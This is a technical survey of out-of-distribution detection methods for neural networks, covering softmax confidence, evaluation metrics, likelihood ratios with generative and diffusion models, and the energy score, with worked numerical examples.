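# Out-of-distribution detection in deep learning: methods, testing and use with learned policies

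## What counts as out of distribution, and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising that an input is unlike the data a neural network was trained on, so that people or other software can choose not to rely on the network's output. It is needed because an ordinary classifier cannot output "none of these". For example, a network that classifies pictures of handwritten digits has ten outputs, one per digit, so it produces a digit and a probability even when the picture shows a letter or a dog.

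In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then fed it typeface letters and random noise. The network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 92% on the letters and 91% on the noise. Both were higher than the 86% it averaged on real digits that it misread.

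### Kinds of unfamiliar input

The training distribution is the process that generated the training data, and researchers normally know it only through that data. An input from the same process is in-distribution, or familiar, and one from a different process is out of distribution, or unfamiliar. Taken literally, this definition is far too broad, since even a new camera or a foggy morning makes the process different, so researchers have to specify which difference they mean.

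Semantic shift changes what the input is, such as when it belongs to a class absent from training, while covariate shift changes how the input looks but not its correct label. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as separate axes. A system with no bicycle category needs a detector for semantic shift when it encounters a bicycle. If a system is deployed at night among familiar categories, it needs a detector for covariate shift because its accuracy will probably drop.

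Most image benchmarks count only semantic shift as OOD. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work, so they wrote one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used set of standard tests. Under their definition, a distribution is OOD if nearly all its probability falls in a region of inputs and labels where the training distribution puts almost none. Their example is a photograph of a car when the dataset contains animals. They count a blurry dog as in-distribution because "dog" is still on the list of labels. The formal definition doesn't fully support this, because if every training photograph is sharp, heavily blurred dogs also fall in a region with almost no training probability. Treating them as in-distribution therefore depends on what the detector is meant to do.

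Benchmarks also divide OOD data by difficulty, into near and far. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues treat photographs of other objects (apples, bottles) as near OOD, and images of digits, textures and scenery as far OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) describes near OOD as semantic shift alone, and far OOD as semantic shift plus a large covariate shift, which makes it easier to detect. Sorting by content no longer works with the thousand classes of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Zhang and colleagues instead sorted datasets by how well existing detectors did on them, so "near" there means little more than "hard for current methods".

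### The maximum softmax probability

A classifier's raw output for one class is a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ … z_K of K classes into probabilities that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The exponential in the softmax exaggerates differences between logits. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 67%. If its logit rises from 2 to 5, its probability rises to 98%.

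Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), as a score (the single number a detector gives each input). A higher MSP indicates a more familiar input. The detector accepts inputs that score at or above a chosen threshold and flags those below it. Hendrycks and Gimpel argued that 92% is useless as an estimate of how likely the network is to be right, but that the ordering of scores is still informative because correctly classified familiar inputs tend to score even higher. A decade later, Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, still describe MSP as the standard baseline for predicting a classifier's errors.

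There is a mathematical reason not to expect low confidence far from the data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network cuts the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. Because there are finitely many regions and each is convex, αx eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on each logit has the form α·sₖ + aₖ, with a fixed slope sₖ and a constant aₖ for each class. If class k has the largest slope, its probability is

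1 / (1 + Σ exp(α(sⱼ − sₖ) + aⱼ − aₖ)), summing over the other classes j.

Every sⱼ − sₖ is negative, so the sum approaches zero and the probability approaches 1. This holds for almost every direction x, as long as no two classes have the same linear part in the region.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. When they tested the construction on noise images, the median scaling needed to reach 99.9% confidence was 1.5 on a digit network and 8.1 on a CIFAR-10 network. After they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, every normally trained network still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the problem by adding an extra class whose probability dominates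 far from the data. None of this fully explains the observation with the letters, which have ordinary pixel values and went through a network with a smoother unit than ReLU, though the theorem makes it less surprising.

### Two numbers for ranking

Suppose a detector scores three familiar and three unfamiliar inputs, with high meaning familiar. The numbers are invented.

| Score | Input |
|---|---|
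| 0.99 | familiar |
| 0.95 | unfamiliar |
| 0.90 | familiar |
| 0.70 | familiar |
| 0.60 | unfamiliar |
| 0.40 | unfamiliar |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random familiar input ranks as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Three familiar and three unfamiliar inputs make nine pairs. The familiar input scored 0.99 ranks above all three unfamiliar ones, and those scored 0.90 and 0.70 each rank above two, so AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gives 1.

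FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. With only three familiar inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all of them, which puts the threshold at 0.70. The detector then accepts one in three unfamiliar inputs, so FPR95 is 33%. If the lowest familiar score drops from 0.70 to 0.30, AUROC falls to 5/9, or 0.56, but FPR95 rises to 100%, because the threshold must drop to 0.30 and the detector then accepts every unfamiliar input. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring familiar inputs, whereas AUROC averages over all of them.

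The same gap appears in real results. Hein and colleagues used confidence to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers and got a seemingly good AUROC of 0.85, but an FPR95 of 78%. Hendrycks and Gimpel also got an AUROC of 0.85 for digits against letters, and 0.95 for CIFAR-10 against photographs of scenes. They got only 0.61 for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs, though they note that the weblogs were unusually close to the training data.

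The "FP" in FPR95 stands for "false positive", and papers disagree about which inputs are positive. Much of the image literature treats acceptance as the positive outcome, so a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector accepts, whereas work on safety monitoring usually treats the alarm as positive, so a false positive is a good input that the monitor rejects. Some image papers differ too, and Zhang and colleagues define OOD inputs as positive. Taken literally, their definition makes FPR95 the share of familiar inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones, which is 67% instead of 33% for the six scores in the table. AUROC is the same under either convention. It is safer to call a familiar input that the detector flags a *false alarm* and an unfamiliar input that it accepts a *miss*. FPR95 in the sense defined above is then the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm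 rate.

### Unfamiliar, wrong and unsafe

All of these measurements concern whether an input is unfamiliar. People who deploy a detector usually care about something else, either whether the model's output is wrong or whether harm will follow. Take a car with a network that reads signs and signals:

| Unfamiliar? | Wrong? | Unsafe? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | no | A snow-covered stop sign, unlike any in training, read correctly |
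| no | yes | yes | An ordinary stop sign in daylight read as a speed limit |
| yes | yes | no | A new kind of parking sign read as an old kind, while the car drives past |
| yes | yes | yes | A new road-closure sign read as a speed limit |
| no | no | yes | A green light read correctly, while a lorry runs the red on the crossing road |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag the snowy sign but not the misread stop sign. No check on the car's reader alone could catch the problem in the last row, because the reader made no mistake. Whether harm follows in that case depends on the rest of the road and on the car's policy, a learned rule that maps what an agent observes to an action.

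Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, describe another way the categories can differ. They worked with a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images in their dataset met the approach conditions specified for the system. They removed the rest before training, because training on those images would have made them in distribution even though they were outside the network's intended use.

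### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that the field has been evaluating monitors on the wrong task. A monitor is a separate component that checks a model's inputs, internal state or outputs and can raise an alarm. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output is correct, and they want a monitor to accept every input in that scope and reject all others. They see OOD detection as a proxy for this task, based on the assumption that a network performs well on data like its training set and badly on other data.

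To test how well OOD detection substitutes for detecting a network's errors, they simulated a flawless OOD detector, which was possible because they knew which images were unfamiliar. They paired each of three familiar image datasets with nine unfamiliar sets, covering new classes, covariate shifts and deliberately manipulated images, and ran two networks on all 27 combinations. They then counted how many of each network's errors the detector would discard. Even with new classes, where every unfamiliar image is an error by definition, the median share of errors discarded was below 93%, because the networks also misclassified familiar images, which the detector accepted. With covariate shifts and manipulated images, the detector discarded a smaller share of the errors and also discarded many correct predictions.

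The 7% depends on the mix of inputs, so it may not hold in other settings. Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of familiar images and is tested on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 from new classes. A perfect OOD detector catches 1,000 of the 1,050 errors, or 95%. With only 100 new-class images, it catches 100 of 150, or 67%. The detector therefore misses a larger share of errors when unfamiliar inputs are rarer than in a balanced benchmark, as is usually hoped in deployment.

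Guérin and colleagues also object that nobody can say where "unfamiliar" starts. They brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps, and the network's accuracy went from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. Any line between familiar and unfamiliar along that series is arbitrary, whereas each single prediction is right or wrong. (Even that has limits. They ask whether one badly washed-out dog is still a dog.)

In *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Averly and Chao (2023) define the detector's task relative to a given classifier f. The detector should accept an input x with true label y if f(x) = y and reject it otherwise. It should always reject inputs from new classes, since the classifier has no correct label to give them. Whether it should accept a covariate-shifted image depends on whether the classifier labels that image correctly.

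Averly and Chao compared two networks on ImageNet-R, a set of familiar ImageNet classes in unfamiliar styles. A standard network labelled 36% of the images correctly, while a network pre-trained with CLIP, a method that learns from images paired with text, labelled 61% correctly. They then used MSP to try to reject every restyled image, with the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary ones. The standard network accepted 72% of the restyled images and the CLIP network accepted 92%. By that test the CLIP network has the worse detector, but many of the images it failed to reject are ones it labelled correctly. Still, because it accepted 92% of the set and labelled only 61% correctly, at least 31% of the set was both accepted and mislabelled.

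The definition also affects which score looks best, so the choice of what to count can make MSP look outdated or hard to beat. Averly and Chao compared MSP with four later methods, including the energy score, which combines all the logits. MSP was the best at detecting misclassified familiar images on every network they tried, but no method was consistently best at detecting new classes. Shin and Kim also report that OOD detectors based on a network's internal features consistently do worse than MSP at predicting errors.

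Counting errors seems right for a monitor meant to discard bad predictions, but it does not suit every use. Someone collecting photographs of species missing from a catalogue wants the new species, so it would be unfair to penalise the detector for passing images of known species that the classifier misidentifies. Counting errors also doesn't measure harm directly. Dario and colleagues report a monitor's "safety gain", the share of dangerous images it filters out, but they treat an image as dangerous whenever the runway detector errs on it, which includes drawing its box too loosely around the runway. The model-specific definition also requires a prediction that can be marked right or wrong. A likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an input is under two models of the data, supplies no class label, so an error-based test can evaluate it only in combination with a particular classifier.

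## Scoring an input by likelihood ratio

The maximum softmax probability compares one class with the others, so it can be high for an input that resembles nothing in the training data. A more direct approach is to model the inputs themselves with a generative model, which is a network that learns the distribution of its training data. Many generative models can compute the likelihood of an input, which is its probability under the model (or its probability density, if the data are continuous). The obvious detector uses such a model, trained on the familiar data, and flags any input with a low likelihood.

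This works much worse than it sounds. On some standard pairs of datasets, reversing the detector's verdicts would make it a good one.

### Unfamiliar inputs with high likelihoods

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested Glow, a type of generative model called a flow. A flow turns an image into simple, random-looking numbers through reversible steps, which lets researchers compute the image's probability density exactly. They reported likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower value means a higher likelihood.

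After training on CIFAR-10, Glow assigned a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per pixel value and the CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference was about 3,300 bits per image. The same thing happened after training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. Glow averaged 2.96 bits per pixel value on new clothing pictures and 1.83 on MNIST digits, which were not in its training data.

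Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal in PixelCNN, which predicts an image one pixel at a time, and in a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glows made almost no difference. Stopping the training early wouldn't have helped either, because the house numbers had higher likelihoods throughout. The effect did not occur in the other direction, as a Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 higher likelihoods. Images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood of all, at 0.59 bits.

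Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem with DNA in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They wanted to identify bacteria from short sequences of the letters A, C, G and T, but many such sequences come from bacteria that nobody has catalogued. They trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence and predicts each next letter, on ten known genera. The likelihood it assigned to a sequence separated these genera from newly discovered ones with an AUROC of only 0.626.

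Looking for the reason, they found that the likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the percentage of letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. A sequence from an unknown genus could get a high likelihood from its GC-content without having any of the patterns that distinguish the known genera. Black pixels had a similar effect in Fashion-MNIST. The share of an image that was pure black had a correlation of 0.85 with its log-likelihood, and MNIST digits are mostly black.

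### Cancelling the background

Ren and colleagues model an input x = x₁ … x_D as a mixture of two parts. The background part x_B reflects general statistics such as GC-content, and the semantic part x_S contains the patterns specific to the training data. In a text, very common words would be background and topic words semantic. If the two parts are independent, the likelihood factors:

p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S)

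The background usually covers most of the positions, so p(x_B) can dominate the product. It would be better to use p(x_S) alone, but nobody knows which positions are semantic. Ren and colleagues therefore train a second model, p₀, that captures only the background, and score the input by the logarithm of the ratio:

LLR(x) = log [p(x) / p₀(x)] = log [p(x_B) / p₀(x_B)] + log [p(x_S) / p₀(x_S)]

A high value means the input is familiar. The method relies on two assumptions about the models. The first is that both describe the background equally well, so p(x_B) ≈ p₀(x_B) and the first term is close to zero. The second is that p is more sharply peaked than p₀ on the semantic part, because p was trained on data with the semantic patterns intact, and this makes the remaining term informative.

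Their models are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each symbol from the ones before it, written x_<d. The log-likelihood is then a sum over positions, and so is the log ratio:

LLR(x) = Σ log [p(x_d | x_<d) / p₀(x_d | x_<d)], summing over d = 1 … D

When the two models give a symbol the same probability, its term is zero. The score is then roughly the sum of the terms at the semantic positions, which nobody has to label. In this form, the background and semantic parts don't have to be independent either, as long as the background terms of the two models add up to about the same total.

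Take two invented sequences of ten symbols, eight background and two semantic.

| | Familiar sequence | Unfamiliar sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Each background symbol, both models | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Each semantic symbol, main model | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Each semantic symbol, background model | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Log-likelihood, main model | −6.57 | −5.00 |
| Log-likelihood, background model | −8.32 | −4.56 |
| Log ratio | 1.75 | −0.45 |

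The familiar sequence has a log-likelihood of 8 ln 0.5 + 2 ln 0.6 = −6.57. The unfamiliar one has 8 ln 0.8 + 2 ln 0.2 = −5.00, so it wrongly scores higher. The eight background terms cancel in the ratio, leaving a log ratio of 2 ln (0.6/0.25) = 1.75 for the familiar sequence and 2 ln (0.2/0.25) = −0.45 for the unfamiliar one, so the familiar sequence now scores higher.

The ranking in this example depends heavily on the first assumption. If the background model had given the unfamiliar sequence's background symbols a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.8, their terms would add 8 ln (0.8/0.6) = 2.30 to the score. The unfamiliar sequence would then score 1.86 and again rank as more familiar. Over hundreds of letters or pixels, a much smaller mismatch per symbol could have the same effect.

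### Training the background model

Ren and colleagues corrupt the training data to get a model that captures the background and little else. They select each position independently with probability μ, the mutation rate, and replace its symbol with a random one from the alphabet (the four DNA letters, or the 256 pixel values). They then train a network on the corrupted copies, using the same architecture as the main model.

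The mutations disrupt long patterns far more than overall proportions. At μ = 0.1, a particular run of ten letters stays unchanged only 35% of the time, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. But a genome's GC-content of 70% falls only to about 68%. Ren and colleagues optionally add an L2 penalty with strength λ, which discourages large weights, making it harder for the network to memorise fine detail. The method takes about twice the computation of a single generative model.

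They tested it on two pairs of image datasets and on the bacteria. For images they used PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN. The bacterial test is more realistic because they split the data by date of discovery. The ten familiar genera were known before 2011, and the unfamiliar test data came from 60 genera first discovered after 2016. They cut every genome into pieces of 250 letters. The table gives mean AUROCs over ten training runs, except for the ensembles, which average the predictions of several classifiers. The ensemble figures come from resampling 30 trained classifiers.

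| Familiar / unfamiliar | Likelihood | Ratio, tuning μ only | Ratio, tuning μ and λ | Maximum softmax probability | Ensemble of 20 classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST / MNIST | 0.089 | 0.973 | 0.994 | 0.734 | 0.857 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.910 | 0.946 |
| Known / new bacteria | 0.626 | 0.732 | 0.755 | 0.634 | 0.695 |

The ratio does far better than plain likelihood on the images. Its results against classifiers are more mixed, as the ensemble did slightly better on CIFAR-10 but needed class labels, which the ratio did not. On bacteria the ratio was the best of the methods compared, but 0.755 still means that it ranks about one pair in four wrongly. Distant relatives of the known genera were easier to detect than close ones.

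Ren and colleagues chose μ using OOD data that did not overlap with the final test data. They used typeface letters (the NotMNIST dataset) for the clothing test, grey versions of CIFAR-10 for the house numbers, and 60 genera discovered between 2011 and 2016 for the bacteria. Someone deploying the method would also need OOD data to choose μ.

They also tried doing without one for Fashion-MNIST. They used training images with 2% of their pixels mutated as the unfamiliar set and chose μ = 0.1 and λ = 100, which gave an AUROC of 0.958 on MNIST. Their conclusion that the settings are easy to tune looks optimistic, because in their own tuning results the same settings gave only 0.414 on the typeface letters, worse than chance, and the best of the nine combinations they tried there reached 0.798. The result also depended on details unrelated to the theory. Rescaling the pixel values before feeding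 them to the network lowered the AUROC on MNIST from 0.994 to 0.936.

### Competing explanations

Background statistics are one account of why likelihood fails, and there are at least four others.

Nalisnick and colleagues pointed to variance. CIFAR-10 and SVHN have roughly the same average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them. If two datasets q and p share a mean x₀, a second-order expansion of the log-likelihood around x₀ makes q's average lead over p approximately

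½ Tr[H (Σ_q − Σ_p)],

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood at x₀, Σ_q and Σ_p are the datasets' covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal. A density with a peak at the mean curves downwards there, so H is negative, and the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood. For a simplified Glow they showed that this expression favours SVHN whatever the network's weights are. In their words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. They confirmed a prediction of this account by fading images towards grey, which raised their likelihood. The expansion is crude, as they admit, but it does explain why the effect runs one way.

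Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, blamed complexity. Simple images get high likelihoods whatever they show. In one of their experiments, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes, they started from random noise and smoothed it step by step to make it simpler. Their correction uses an ordinary file compressor:

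S(x) = log₂ p(x) + L(x)

Here L(x) is the length of the compressed image in bits, and a high score means the image is familiar. Suppose a flat image has log₂ p(x) = −2,000 and compresses to 1,500 bits, while a detailed familiar photograph has log₂ p(x) = −10,000 and compresses to 11,000 bits. The flat image has the higher likelihood, but it scores −500 and the photograph scores +1,000. The score is again a log ratio, because an ideal compressor for a distribution q uses −log₂ q(x) bits on x. The compressor replaces Ren and colleagues' background model and needs no training or tuning.

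Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, found that flows learn correlations between neighbouring pixels and general-purpose image transformations, which work about as well on any other dataset. A flow's layers repeatedly hide part of the image and predict it from the rest. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) reports that later layers also rely on information from earlier ones to make that prediction. Kirichenko and colleagues modified these layers to encourage the flow to learn the meaning of the image, and detection improved.

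A fourth group of researchers thought a detector should flag unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. Imagine 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The single most probable sequence is 100 heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a different coin, because nearly all the probability belongs to the many sequences with about 75 heads, which form the typical set. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that a model's typical set may not coincide with its region of highest density.

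*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) presents such a test. It measures how far the average log-likelihood of a batch of inputs lies from the average on the training data. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged every batch of ten house-number images and about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. With batches of two, it flagged only 42% of the house-number batches, which is a serious limitation for a monitor that has to judge each input on its own.

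Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, rejected the typicality argument. If house numbers had a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, collecting enough CIFAR-10 photographs would eventually turn up a house number, which nobody expects. The typical set is also arbitrary. For 100 tosses of a coin biased towards heads, replacing one sequence of 75 heads and 25 tails in the typical set with the sequence of 100 heads gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable.

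They think the models are wrong about the unfamiliar images, and that very small errors are enough to rank these above familiar ones. Suppose there are a million possible familiar images, all equally probable, and 10,000 unfamiliar ones that should have probability zero. A model that shifts 1% of its probability to the unfamiliar images gives each of them 0.01/10,000, or one in a million. Each familiar image now has 0.99 in a million, so every unfamiliar image ranks above every familiar one. Yet 99% of the model's samples would still be familiar images, and its average log-likelihood on familiar data would fall by only 0.01. With 100 unfamiliar images, shifting 0.01% is enough.

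This seems the most convincing account of how a model can generate good images and still fail as a detector. It depends on the two datasets having no images in common, which Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath concede is untestable. It also doesn't explain alone which unfamiliar images will get the extra probability. The accounts based on complexity and local pixel patterns are more useful for that. The explanations are therefore more compatible than they look, and they differ most on whether a better generative model would solve the problem.

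### Why the best test is a ratio

An older argument for ratios doesn't depend on why likelihood fails. Suppose familiar inputs come from a distribution p_in and unfamiliar ones from a known distribution p_out. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, from 1933, states that among all tests with a given false-alarm rate, the one with the fewest misses flags the inputs with the lowest ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x).

The reason is a matter of budgeting. Flagging an input x costs p_in(x) in false alarms and gains p_out(x) in detections, so a limited budget of false alarms should go to the inputs with the most gain per unit of cost. Take three kinds of input and a budget of 5%:

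| Kind of input | p_in | p_out |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.91 | 0.39 |

A detector that flags the least probable inputs uses up its allowed false alarms on A and catches 1% of the unfamiliar inputs, while one that uses the ratio flags B and catches 60%. Because the ratio is the best choice at every false-alarm rate, it also gives the highest possible AUROC.

For continuous data, the ratio also has the advantage that it stays the same when the coordinates change. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath discuss a result by Le Lan and Dinh that a change of coordinates can reorder densities in almost any way. For example, if squares have sides spread evenly between 0 and 1, every side length has the same density, but if the same squares are described by area, small ones have a higher density than large ones. In a ratio of two densities, the conversion factor appears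 in both and cancels.

The likelihood ratio is difficult to use because nobody knows p_out. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that existing scores are already ratios, each with its own assumption about what the unfamiliar data look like.

| Score | Implied distribution of unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | Constant, with all inputs equally probable |
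| Ren and colleagues' ratio | Training data with random mutations |
| Serrà and colleagues' complexity score | Proportional to 2^(−L(x)), so inputs that compress well are probable |
| Ratio to a model that sees only small patches | Inputs with familiar local detail and unfamiliar overall structure |
| Ratio to a model of general images | A large, miscellaneous picture collection |
| Entropy of a classifier's probabilities | Familiar inputs, reweighted towards those with uncertain labels |

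This helps explain why plain likelihood fails. It would be the best test if unfamiliar inputs were spread evenly over all possible images, as *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) also shows. But an image picked at random from all possible images looks like television static, not like a house number.

Zhang and Wischik conclude that the likelihood ratio is a principled method and not a patch. This is right about the ratio to the true p_out, but it gives less support to any particular score, because almost any positive score s(x) becomes a ratio if one defines p_out as proportional to p_in(x)/s(x). They do this for the entropy score and say they know of no work on what its implied distribution looks like. The merit of a score depends on whether its implied distribution resembles the inputs that the detector will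 receive.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that for practically any score there are unfamiliar distributions on which it does no better than chance, even with perfect knowledge of p_in. Their example starts with a round, bell-shaped cloud of points in the plane. They move each point around the centre, keeping its distance fixed, until it lies on one diagonal line. The points now have a different distribution, but each keeps its original density under p_in, so a likelihood test can't tell the two distributions apart.

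*Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) shows the trade-off in practice, with AUROCs for a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST.

| Unfamiliar set | Likelihood | Ren and colleagues' ratio | Complexity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.630 | 0.967 | 0.629 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
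| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.905 |
| LSUN scenes | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

Ren and colleagues' ratio corrects the well-known failure on digits but greatly worsens a near-perfect result on house numbers. The complexity score lowers detection of noise and scenes to about chance, presumably because both are hard to compress and so get a large bonus. Averaged over all eight unfamiliar sets in the comparison, likelihood gets 0.85, Ren and colleagues' ratio 0.91 and the complexity score 0.80. These differences are much smaller than the results on clothing and digits alone would suggest. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports that methods which train an extra network on perturbed inputs fail on certain unfamiliar datasets.

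The comparison model p₀ matters just as much for data other than images. For text, both p and p₀ can be language models, and p₀ again determines which differences the ratio measures.

### Diffusion models and the position in 2025 and 2026

Most of the results above come from models that are no longer the best image generators. Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and generate new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. They fit images far better than Glow did, so we can use them to test whether better models solve the problem.

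Diffusion models have so far not fixed the weakness of likelihood scores seen in earlier models. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that an image's complexity also strongly affects its likelihood under a diffusion model, mainly through the low-noise steps. It proposed another likelihood ratio that corrects for complexity. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) notes that computing the diffusion likelihood exactly does not remove the weakness.

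*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a better fit can make detection worse. The researchers fitted a Gaussian density model to the internal features of an ImageNet classifier. The same model underlies the Mahalanobis distance, a score based on distance from the training data. As they degraded the model by replacing its covariance with a trivial one, it got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath had seen something similar with Glow. They treated one trained Glow as the true distribution and trained a second, worse one on its samples. The true model separated its own samples from photographs of faces with an AUROC of 0.96, and the worse one reached 0.98. By the Neyman-Pearson argument, errors in p(x) help detection when they make it behave more like p_in(x)/p_out(x).

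Many diffusion-based detectors therefore ignore the likelihood and use reconstruction. They add noise to an input, have the model remove it, and treat a large difference from the original as a sign of unfamiliarity. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) explains why this can also fail. Suppose all familiar images lie at −1 or +1 on some scale and all unfamiliar ones lie at 0. Heavy noise hides which of the two familiar groups an image came from, so the model reconstructs it as the average, 0. That reconstruction is off by 1 for every familiar image and exactly right for every unfamiliar one. With less noise, the group is still identifiable, and familiar images have the smaller error.

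Their own detector adds a second measurement. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions and records how strongly an intermediate layer of the network reacts. In the example, a small nudge changes the model's prediction most when the input is halfway between the two groups, so a strong reaction indicates an unfamiliar input even when the reconstruction is perfect. They scale both measurements using familiar data and take a weighted average, with higher values indicating a less familiar input. They use no OOD data for tuning and choose the layer using rotated and flipped copies of familiar images as a stand-in.

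They compared detectors on twelve pairs drawn from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with a hundred classes), SVHN and CelebA, a set of celebrity faces.

| Detector, using a diffusion model | Mean AUROC | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.584 | not reported |
| Complexity score | 0.576 | not reported |
| DDPM-OOD (reconstruction) | 0.817 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore (uncertainty of the denoised image) | 0.838 | 9.48 |
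| DUO | 0.897 | 0.28 |

The diffusion likelihood performs barely above chance, and correcting it for complexity doesn't help. Javid and colleagues did not include Ren and colleagues' ratio, so the table doesn't show whether a trained background model would do better here. They also invented the winning method, and its average includes some poor results. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, DUO gets 0.657 against CIFAR-10 and 0.544 against faces.

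Another option is to keep using a density but model something other than pixels. Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on an image classifier's internal features to test whether pixels were causing the problem. This also changes the assumption behind the score, because inputs spread evenly over the feature space are not spread evenly over all possible images.

All of these detectors need a generative model trained on the familiar data. Javid and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of DUO, since it may be impractical when familiar data are scarce or training is expensive.

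## Scoring an input by energy

The energy score uses only the logits of an ordinary classifier, so it needs no generative model and can be computed wherever the maximum softmax probability (MSP) can. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They claimed that it separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than MSP does, which is often true. They also claimed that it tracks the probability density of the inputs, but their argument doesn't show this for an ordinary classifier.

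### From logits to energy

An energy-based model assigns each input a number, its energy, which should be low for inputs like the training data. Liu and colleagues obtain one by taking minus the logarithm of the softmax function's denominator:

E(x) = −log [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

A low energy means the input is familiar, and the detector flags inputs whose energy is above a threshold. (Many papers flip the sign so that high means familiar.)

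The relation to MSP is exact. If z_max is the largest logit, then

log MSP(x) = z_max − log Σ exp(zₖ) = z_max + E(x)

MSP depends only on the gaps between logits, whereas energy also depends on their overall level. Two invented outputs of a three-class network show the difference:

| Logits | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | 0.9999 | −10.0 |
| (3, −7, −7) | 0.9999 | −3.0 |

The top logit exceeds the others by 10 in both rows, so the MSP is the same, but the energies are far apart. Liu and colleagues report a similar case from a real network trained on CIFAR-10. A CIFAR-10 photograph had an MSP of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while an image of a house number had an MSP of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11.

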